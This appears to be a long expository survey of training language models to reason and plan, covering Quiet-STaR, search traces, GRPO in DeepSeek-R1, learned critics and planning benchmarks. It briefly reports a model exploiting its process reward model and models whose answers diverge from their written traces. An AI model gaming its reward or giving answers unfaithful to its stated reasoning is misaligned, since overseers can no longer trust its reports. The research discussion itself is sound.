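STaR needs questions with known answers. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, extended the idea to ordinary web text, where the "answer" is whatever the author wrote next. During training, the model generates several short hidden thoughts after every token. A small added network then decides how much weight to give the prediction made after a thought and how much to give the ordinary one. Each thought earns the reward

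$$r_j=\log p_j(X)-\log\bar p(X)$$

where $X$ is the next few tokens of the real text, $p_j(X)$ is the probability the model gives them after thought $j$, and $\bar p(X)$ is the average over the thoughts sampled at that point. Suppose that one thought gives the real continuation a probability of 0.04 and another gives it 0.01. The average is 0.025, so the rewards are 0.47 and −0.92. A policy gradient makes the first thought more likely. The researchers ignored negative rewards because training was more stable without them.

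Rewarding a thought for helping to predict several upcoming tokens worked better than rewarding it for only the next one. This partly addresses the weakness of next-token training, because the reward now reflects the thought's effect on later text. But a human author has already written that text, so the reward teaches the model to anticipate where a text is going rather than to choose a first step that will help its own answer succeed.

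A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained in this way improved on two tests without practicing on either:

| Training text | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| General web pages | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| Mathematical web pages | 10.9% | 47.2% |

In these tests the model answered directly, with only hidden thoughts to help. Written reasoning had a much larger effect. When the model wrote eight full solutions to each of 128 GSM8K problems, with the most common answer taken as final, it scored 40.6% without hidden thoughts and 47.7% with them. Hidden thoughts hardly improved the prediction of an average token and helped mainly with difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

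Generating a thought before every token also takes a lot of compute. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) therefore trains a model in stages, using reinforcement learning in the last one to return it to ordinary next-token prediction without generating thoughts. Any foresight the model retains after that stage no longer appears as text.

### What written steps add

Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer do a longer chain of computation than its fixed number of layers allows in a single pass. After it writes "23 − 20 = 3", the next pass can start from the 3 instead of working it out again, so the written steps serve as working memory. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the tokens as the state that carries a process across separate computations, each of which starts with no memory of its own.

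If this is right, a trace should still work when only the stored results remain. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested this on multiplication and dynamic programming problems and reported that removing every token except numbers and symbols made little difference. Replacing each written number with a single special token improved accuracy on products of five-digit numbers but lowered it on problems where that token had to hold larger values.

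Storing numbers in the text does not seem to be enough for solving word problems. Wei and colleagues had models write only an equation before the answer, which helped little on GSM8K, where much of the difficulty lies in turning a story into arithmetic. They also had models write a row of dots as long as the equation, which gave the network extra passes but nothing to store. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, both with the dots and when the reasoning came after the answer. For these models, the benefit depended on writing useful content before the answer.

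Written steps also let a model try an option, reject it and return to an earlier point. Solutions in textbooks and training sets rarely show this, because authors usually delete their failed attempts.

### Training on failed branches

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on failed attempts as well as successful ones. They used the arithmetic game Countdown, with four starting numbers and a target between 10 and 100. There are 24 possible first operations, 12 second ones and four third ones, which gives 1,152 sequences. They ran twelve simple search strategies on 500,000 puzzles and used a program to write out every state visited as text.

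In one of these traces, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The search first tries 74 − 44 = 30 and lists possible next steps. It then tries four other opening operations, but none leads to 18 in the steps it explores. Finally, it returns to the first branch and reaches 18 with 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

The researchers trained one 250-million-parameter model on these traces and another on correct solutions only. Only 57% of the search traces ended in success, but the model trained on them solved 51.3% of new puzzles, compared with 25.7% for the other model. The comparison somewhat favors search, because a trace counts as correct if it reaches the target at any point, whereas the other model has one attempt. With three independent attempts, each with a 26% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time, though a model's attempts at the same puzzle tend to fail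 together. Even so, the model trained on search traces could search within its own text, like Google DeepMind's board-game model, and it also did the arithmetic there.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the search model further. STaR, which learns no values, added about five percentage points, and a policy-gradient method with a critic added about six. The researchers had hoped that the critic would help the model explore and combine parts of different attempts, but on this evidence it helped little. The improved models solved about 36% of the training puzzles that the original search had failed to solve, and about 4% of a set that none of the twelve strategies could solve. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), inserts steps from the best solution into the model's own failed searches to show how it could have recovered from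 each wrong step.

#### Learning where to return

In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to choose how far back to go after a failure. At each point the model can continue, finish or name an earlier step to return to. It first learns from perfect solutions. It then explores while an exact checker marks the branches that fail, and each failure becomes a training example that shows the right step to return to. At run time, a program outside the model removes the abandoned steps from the prompt and, in some versions, leaves a short note about what went wrong.

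| Task | Trained on perfect solutions | Trained on failures too |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The abstract puts the Blocksworld gain at 13 points, but the detailed results give 21.

The largest gain was on the hidden graph, the task that allows the least foresight. The model receives only the moves available from its current node, so it cannot identify a dead end until it reaches one. Like the robot with the heavy block, it has to try an option and choose again if that option fails. Nearly half the times it went back, it returned to exactly the choice that had caused the failure.

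In Blocksworld, where the whole problem is visible from the start, backtracking explains much less of the improvement. The model trained on failures solved nearly 700 tasks that the other model did not, and Beresnev and colleagues report that backtracking helped in just over 11% of them. Most of the improvement must come from something else, perhaps the extra examples gathered during exploration. On Sudoku, more training on failures made backtracking more accurate but usually lowered the number of puzzles solved. A model can go back to the right step and still fail if it then picks another bad one.

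### Is the text the plan?

All these methods assume that a trace helps because of its content. Kambhampati's group tested this assumption on mazes, where a program can check every line of a trace. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. One model was trained only on mazes and their solutions. For another, each solution was preceded by a correct record of an A* search, listing the cells it considered and their costs. For a third, the records were shuffled, so each maze was followed by the record of a search through a different maze and then by its own correct solution.

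The models trained on one type of maze, and the tests included others:

| Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Similar, with short dead ends | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Similar, with long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze it was given, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct traces. The researchers also trained a second pair of models on mazes with loops. On new mazes of that type, the model trained on swapped traces scored 89.1% and the one trained on correct traces scored 56.2%.

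Reinforcement learning weakened the link between written traces and correct answers. After training with GRPO, which rewarded only the solution, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces for looped mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This is a reason for caution about models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose traces also grew longer under a reward for the final answer.

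#### How far the result reaches

The strongest evidence on the other side is in the same paper's appendix, where the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already trained on ordinary text, with traces in plain English. On mazes of the training type, the model scored at least 98% whether it was trained with solutions only, correct traces or swapped traces. On mazes with long corridors, it scored 78.2% with solutions only, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped ones, so correct content helped and irrelevant content did not. Valmeekam and colleagues consider the appendix largely consistent with their main result, because swapped traces still led to far higher accuracy than the model's 1.3% before fine-tuning. However, training on solutions alone is a fairer comparison, and it also led to far higher accuracy than 1.3%.

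It is also unclear why swapped traces helped the small models so much. A search through the wrong maze contains no information about the right path, so the network must have found the path in some other way. The trace may have given it extra passes for computation, or training on traces may have taught it about grids and neighboring cells. Rows of dots did not help the models that Wei and colleagues tested, but nobody had trained those models to use them. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace may act as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand it. They claim only that traces need not have meaning.

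The experiment therefore shows that text can be useful without being meaningful. It doesn't show that the text is unused in problems where each step depends on the previous result. If a network cannot do a long calculation in a single pass, it has to store the intermediate results somewhere, and the written tokens are an obvious place. The tokens could still encode those results in a way that differs from their English meaning, a possibility that *State over Tokens* emphasizes.

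#### Reading a trace for look-ahead

A trace that includes rejected options and backtracking resembles planning, but a model trained on such traces would write detours even if its answer were already fixed. Trace length is also an unreliable sign of planning. On mazes like those in its training data, the small model wrote longer traces when A* needed a longer search, but this correlation disappeared on a different type of maze. Given 100 trivial problems with no walls between start and goal, the model solved five and often wrote until it ran out of space.

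A model may also write a valid trace and then not use it. In about 8% of responses from the model trained on correct traces, the search was valid and led to one path, but the model gave a different path as its answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), from the same group, adds that companies may show users a summary instead of the tokens the model wrote.

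Changing the text of a reasoning trace can test whether a model's choice depends on the alternatives written there. Suppose a model playing Countdown rejects an opening operation because its trace says the operation leads to 54 instead of 18. If the 54 is changed to 18 and the model now chooses that opening, the written result was guiding the decision. If the choice stays the same, the line may have had no effect, or the model may have detected the false arithmetic. Telling these apart requires examining the network's activity while it writes.

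## DeepSeek-R1 and training without a value function

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe training it without Q-learning or a value function. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME competition with one answer each, about the same as the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 (79.2%). According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, open-source developers largely abandoned critics (learned value functions) after R1's success.

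R1 is therefore the best-known counterexample to the idea that language models need a learned value function to solve multi-step problems. Researchers still disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new, and some have since gone back to training with a value function.

### How GRPO works

R1's training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

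$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Take a group of four in which only the first answer is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.73 and −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all four answers are correct, or all are wrong, the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

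Giving every token in an answer equal credit is crude, because a wrong answer can contain a good first step. Comparing several answers partly corrects for this. Suppose that only the first of four answers is correct, so it receives 1.73 and the others receive −0.58 each. The first two open with the same good step, but the second then makes an arithmetic slip. The other two open with the same bad step. The good opening receives 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15 in total, the bad opening receives −1.15, and the slip receives −0.58. GRPO thus rewards an early step for what it makes possible later, which next-token training does not do directly. It uses the results of complete attempts and does not store an estimate of any step's value.

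The full objective limits how far each update can go:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\right]$$

Here $G$ is the group size, $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL penalty. Once a correct answer is $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable as it was, the clipped term gives no further gain for raising its probability in that round. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could gradually move far from its starting point.

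### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero is the clearest test of this recipe. DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model with 671 billion parameters, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers in mathematics and for code that passed tests, and a second reward encouraged it to put its reasoning between special tags. At each training step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the most common of several answers was taken as its final answer. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

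The traces also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly checked its work, went back and tried other approaches. In one example, it squared both sides of an equation, worked on the result, then wrote "Wait" and started again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. But longer traces contain more of most words, so the count doesn't show that the model reflected more often per token.

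The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both answer length and accuracy jumped at that point. The higher limit may explain part of the increase in "wait".

The base model may also have already been able to backtrack. Its training text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this text contained many reasoning traces. To address this concern, the researchers applied similar training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. Traces from o1 are therefore not necessary for such an improvement, although Qwen2-Math-7B could have learned to backtrack from human-written text, which also contains corrections and second attempts.

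The final R1 is weaker evidence about what reward alone can produce. DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples that people and another model had rewritten as readable, first-person reasoning with reflection and verification. Guo and colleagues warn that its vivid style mainly reflects the developers' choices.

R1 and R1-Zero have no separate search program, so any look-ahead at run time must happen in the trace or in the network's activity. The maze experiments showed that a trace can resemble a search without guiding the answer, so the backtracking in R1-Zero's traces suggests planning but does not prove it.

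### Why DeepSeek left out values and search

A critic has to predict the final reward from a partial answer. Guo and colleagues argue that this is especially hard when the model revises its work, because later text may contradict the partial answer. For example, if the model makes a mistake at token 500, the critic has to estimate whether the model will correct it by token 3,000.

They also compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic, on MATH problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO's result depended heavily on a setting called $\lambda$, which controls how its advantages use the critic's estimates:

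$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\big[r_{t+l}+V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\big]$$

Each bracket contains the reward for one token plus the change in the critic's estimate (the value after the last token is 0). With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave $R-V(s_t)$, the final reward minus a baseline. With the common setting of 0.95, the final reward of a 1,000-token answer has a weight below $10^{-22}$ at the first token, so that token's credit comes almost entirely from the critic's estimates for the next few dozen tokens. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when $\lambda$ was 0.95 but nearly as well when $\lambda$ was 1, which suggests the main problem was bootstrapping rather than the use of a critic.

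DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step, and found three problems. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. Finally, the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model. The researchers considered process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged the benefit too small for the extra computation during large-scale training.

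DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search. The model divided its reasoning into tagged steps, and a value model guided the search. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the cycle. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so DeepSeek limited how many the search could try at each point, and the search often got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to improve from one round to the next, and that kind of improvement had been the key to AlphaGo's success.

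Guo and colleagues describe these as early failures that do not rule out either method, and they give no scores. Tree search did succeed in rStar-Math and AlphaProof, where a computer could check individual steps.

### Does this training add ability?

If GRPO only makes a model's existing good answers more common, the model may be no better at finding plans it could not find before. To test this, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem with $c$ correct answers among $n$ samples, the estimate is

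$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ of the samples, picked at random, are all wrong. If two of eight samples are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

A model can improve at pass@1 while getting worse at pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at the first but causes it to abandon its rare solution to the second:

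| | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO on problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and tested it on new ones and on MATH:

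| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. A version other researchers had trained with GRPO solved 19, all among those 23. A model trained for coding solved 20 of 51 programming problems, and its starting model had solved all but one of those 20. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes correct answers easier to get from the base model but does not create new kinds of reasoning. The theory of how policy gradients lose variety predicts a similar narrowing.

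Adding a critic made little difference. PPO, which uses one, scored 26.8% at pass@1 and 69.2% at pass@256 on the new Omni-MATH problems, about the same as GRPO after 150 steps. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on answers from R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

#### Weak points in the evidence

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model produced at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The programming results support the same conclusion, since a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

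But one of the base model's solutions that the paper presents as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The task is to find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model gets a negative number, identifies this as an error, starts over twice and reaches the right answer, 73. In doing so, it writes 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024 and 805 for one that should be 905. The example shows that base models can backtrack without reinforcement learning, and that they can reach a correct answer through faulty steps.

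The results also vary with the length of training. After 150 steps, all six algorithms in the study were slightly ahead of the base model at pass@256 on MATH, and three were slightly ahead on the new Omni-MATH problems. The clear decline came later, but even 450 steps are few compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. R1-Zero also trained on about 5.3 million answers, more than ten times as many as a 450-step run in the study. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale training would eventually surpass the base model.

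#### The case for new ability

ProRL (2025) trained for longer and reported new solutions. The experiments with rewards for progress and with the steadier version of TBRM also suggest that training can produce new solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite of Yue and colleagues' conclusion.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. If a solution requires 30 correct decisions in a row, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 90%, the chance of a complete solution rises from about one in a billion to 4%. The base model could already make each decision correctly, but nobody could have found the complete solution by sampling from it. This is a real gain in planning ability even if no single step is new.

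The model could not have learned this directly from the 30-step problem, because it would almost never have earned a reward on it. It would have had to improve the individual decisions on easier problems first. As of 2026, researchers still dispute how often such improvements carry over to problems the base model practically never solves, and whether longer training or a better sequence of problems makes this more likely. The finding that 450 steps of training narrowed one model's range does not settle either question.

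### The return of critics

VAPO (2025) brought the critic back for long reasoning traces. Wei, Pu and colleagues list it among several critic-based methods with strong results relative to GRPO. VAPO adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the answer, $H$:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the final reward of a long answer has a weight of about 14% at the first token, regardless of the answer's exact length. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the actual reward and less to the critic's later estimates.

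#### Critics that see more than the model

Other researchers helped the critic by giving it information that the model lacks. In *Le Critique*, published in August 2026, the critic for Sudoku is given the solved grid, so it can check whether a partly filled grid matches the solution so far. For predicting what programs do, it is given three other answers to the same question and their rewards. In both tasks, training with these critics worked better than training with an ordinary critic or with GRPO's group average. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where judging a position would otherwise require solving much of the puzzle.

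*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* explains why other attempts help a critic predict success. The prediction has to account for what earns a reward and how the model is likely to continue, and other attempts provide evidence about both.

The critic's input must not include the rest of the answer being evaluated or that answer's reward. If it did, the critic would predict the reward perfectly, $R-V$ would be 0 for every token, and the model would learn nothing.

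#### Why this is not Q-learning

The critics in *Le Critique* learn from the final rewards of complete attempts, and their only role is to reduce noise. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success until it makes a mistake that lowers the chance to 20%. With $\lambda=1$, the mistake and all the tokens before it get an advantage of −0.9 if the answer fails and 0.1 if it succeeds. For the tokens before the mistake, the advantage averages zero because nine in ten attempts from those points succeed. The mistake gets 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7 on average, which matches the drop in the chance of success from 90% to 20%. Subtracting the critic's estimate doesn't change what the model learns on average, but it reduces the number of attempts needed to learn it.

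Such a critic estimates how well the current model will do, counting the mistakes that model will make. Unlike Q-learning, it neither takes a maximum over next actions nor uses one estimate as the target for another.

Developers discard the critic after training, so the finished model cannot use it to look ahead. The Sudoku critic could not be used then anyway, because it needs the puzzle's solution. AlphaGo and Q♯, by contrast, use their learned values when they run, to choose each move or token. After training with a critic, as after GRPO, any foresight is in the language model's own probabilities.

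#### When a critic helps

With a lower $\lambda$, an accurate critic could assign the −0.7 to the mistake after a single attempt. An inaccurate one would push training in the wrong direction. Wei, Pu and colleagues studied this trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They measure how closely an update's direction matches the ideal one, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and approximate it as

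$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size (the number of attempts behind each update), $\nu$ is the amount of noise, and $c$ is the best match that an unlimited number of attempts could achieve. A critic lowers $\nu$, but its errors can also lower $c$. Take invented values of $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$ for PPO, and $c=1$ and $\nu=400$ for GRPO:

| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
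| 16 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

PPO is better with few attempts and GRPO with many. If a longer task made both methods ten times as noisy, GRPO would need a batch size of about 4,330 to match PPO.

The experiments broadly followed this pattern. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO tied with or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. On longer tasks, in which a 4-billion-parameter model worked at a command line for up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

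In simulated control tasks, where the researchers could vary length alone, GRPO also needed larger batches to overtake PPO on longer tasks. In a pendulum-balancing task, it needed a batch size of 4 to overtake the version of PPO that relied most on its critic when the task lasted five actions, 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200. Versions that relied less on the critic's later estimates stayed competitive up to larger batch sizes. Removing bootstrapping from the version that used it least hardly changed its scores, so much of the critic's benefit in that version came from serving as a baseline.

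Training a critic also takes computation. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update still matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computation. At 2,048 attempts per update, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. These figures come from one training run per setting. The critics also had access to the hidden tests that determined the reward, so an ordinary critic might help less.

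### Long agent tasks

Interest in critics has grown as language models take on tasks with many turns, such as browsing websites or operating software. In these tasks, a single reward comes after dozens of decisions, and GRPO gives every decision the same credit. Generating attempts also takes a lot of computation, about 80% of GRPO's total in the command-line experiments. A method that compares a group of attempts has to wait for the slowest to finish, whereas a method with a critic can learn from a single attempt.

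In *CAPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a critic should judge complete actions, because a website or program responds only after the model finishes a command. Their method, which is similar to ArCHer's, estimates a value before each action and gives all the action's tokens the same advantage. They report better results than PPO and GRPO on answering questions from several documents, searching for academic papers and completing simulated household and shopping tasks.

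An ordinary critic is often not good enough. In one study, a 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded on familiar types of household tasks 67.1% of the time with standard PPO, which trains a critic, and 73.6% with GRPO, which doesn't. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 54.4% with PPO and 72.8% with GRPO.

To find out why, Liu, Kai and colleagues stopped at various points in household and shopping tasks, sampled several actions, and ran the task to the end several times after each. They then checked whether PPO's critic ranked the actions in the same order as the results. It did fairly well near the end of a task, but far from the end its rankings were close to chance. To address this, they added a second estimate, the probability that the model will complete the task. Training rewards actions that raise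 this probability, and gives the estimate less weight when its recent predictions have been poor. This improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points.

Poor rankings would do even more harm in Q-learning, which chooses actions by comparing their values. An agent that relied on this critic would choose almost at random early in a task, when planning matters most. Poor rankings harm PPO less because the model chooses actions without using the critic, and the final reward can still correct the critic's mistakes.

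## Planning tests from Blocksworld to the planning competition

Most benchmarks used to test R1 and similar models score only the final answer. In classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, a program can check every step. Researchers began giving classical planning tasks to language models in 2022, and the early models did so badly that some concluded language models cannot plan. By 2026 the best models solved about as many competition tasks as the best specialized planning programs, although some weaknesses remained.

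### What a planning task contains

Researchers usually write planning tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the possible actions, each with its preconditions (what must be true before it) and its effects (what it changes). A task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In Blocksworld, for example, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The only precondition of the action "put down" is that the hand is holding the block. Its effects are that the block is on the table with nothing on top of it and the hand is empty.

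Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *PlanBench*, give a task in which a red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four actions:

| Action | Main precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Nothing is on yellow | The hand holds yellow |
| Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table |
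| Pick up orange | Nothing is on orange | The hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | Nothing is on red | Orange is on red |

A program called a validator checks that each action in turn is allowed, then that the plan reaches the goal. It would reject a plan that began by picking up the orange block, because the yellow one is still on top. It accepts any plan that works, even if it differs from a reference answer. GPT-4's plan for this task had six actions because it needlessly moved the red block from the blue one to the table, but the plan was valid and counted as a success.

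Grading is therefore exact, whereas a trained network grading a line of algebra can be wrong. Most of the tests below accept any valid plan, and a few require the shortest.

### PlanBench and the retrieval argument

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University released the first version of PlanBench in 2022 and a larger one in 2023. The benchmark covers Blocksworld and a package-delivery domain and tests eight abilities, such as writing a plan, finding an optimal plan, predicting a plan's outcome and replanning after an unexpected change. GPT-4 and an earlier GPT-3 model did poorly on many of these, including the basic task of writing a valid plan.

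Valmeekam and colleagues worried that tests based on everyday tasks cannot distinguish planning from remembering. A model trained on thousands of recipes can write a sensible plan for making soup without working out what each step does. They therefore added obfuscated versions of the tasks. In one, called Mystery Blocksworld, misleading words replace the usual names, so picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". In another, the names are random strings. The rules keep the same structure, so a classical planner does equally well on all the versions.

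Kambhampati argued that language models perform "approximate retrieval" rather than planning, meaning that they assemble text that resembles plans in their training data without working out whether each action is possible. He also pointed out that a model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the problem is, whereas a search takes longer on harder problems. If he was right, models should do fairly well with familiar names and fail with unfamiliar ones, as they did until 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the conventional models, solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld tasks, but conventional models failed almost completely on Mystery Blocksworld.

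OpenAI's o1, which reinforcement learning had trained to write a long reasoning trace, did much better. The Decoder reported these results from Kambhampati's group:

| Test | o1's success rate |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld with ordinary names | 97.8% |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 52.8% |
| Blocksworld with random names | 37.3% |
| Ordinary names, plans of 20 to 40 steps | 23.6% |
| Recognizing that a task has no solution | 27% |

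On 54% of the unsolvable tasks, o1 wrote a complete plan that could not work. The tests cost nearly $1,900, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved everything faster and at almost no cost.

The drop from 97.8% with familiar names to 37.3% with random ones shows that o1 relied heavily on familiar names. But the retrieval argument doesn't easily explain the 37.3%, because a model that only recalls similar plans should have scored close to zero, as older models did. The point about computation also applies less to o1, because a model that writes a trace can spend more tokens on a harder problem. Kambhampati's group called the result the first sign of progress on obfuscated tasks but stressed that the gains were neither general nor robust.

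### New tasks from the planning competition

The most thorough comparison with classical planners is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), first released that November and later revised to include Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the solutions. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps, while PlanBench's have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

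Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validator named VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table compares two language models with Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three planners and a winner at the 2023 competition:

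| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting patterns) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
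| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's overall lead of 11 tasks comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. In Rovers it solved only about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu. The three planners also have different strengths, and using the best of them in each domain would have solved 253 tasks. The word "rival" in the paper's title is therefore accurate, but the claim that Gemini outperforms the planners is true only when it is compared with each one individually.

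Models improved quickly between generations. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with obfuscated ones, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 and 93, respectively.

Some of the valid plans had several hundred steps, and one of GPT-5's, for an elevator problem, had 1,729. If each action had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, a plan of that length would be valid only 18% of the time.

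#### Tasks recognized in disguise

For the obfuscated versions, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer tasks as a result, GPT-5 26% fewer and R1 41% fewer. Gemini's reasoning traces show that it still consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. It could recognize Sokoban, for instance, from rules that describe pushing things around a grid. In the domains it recognized, the model could have drawn on what it had read about them.

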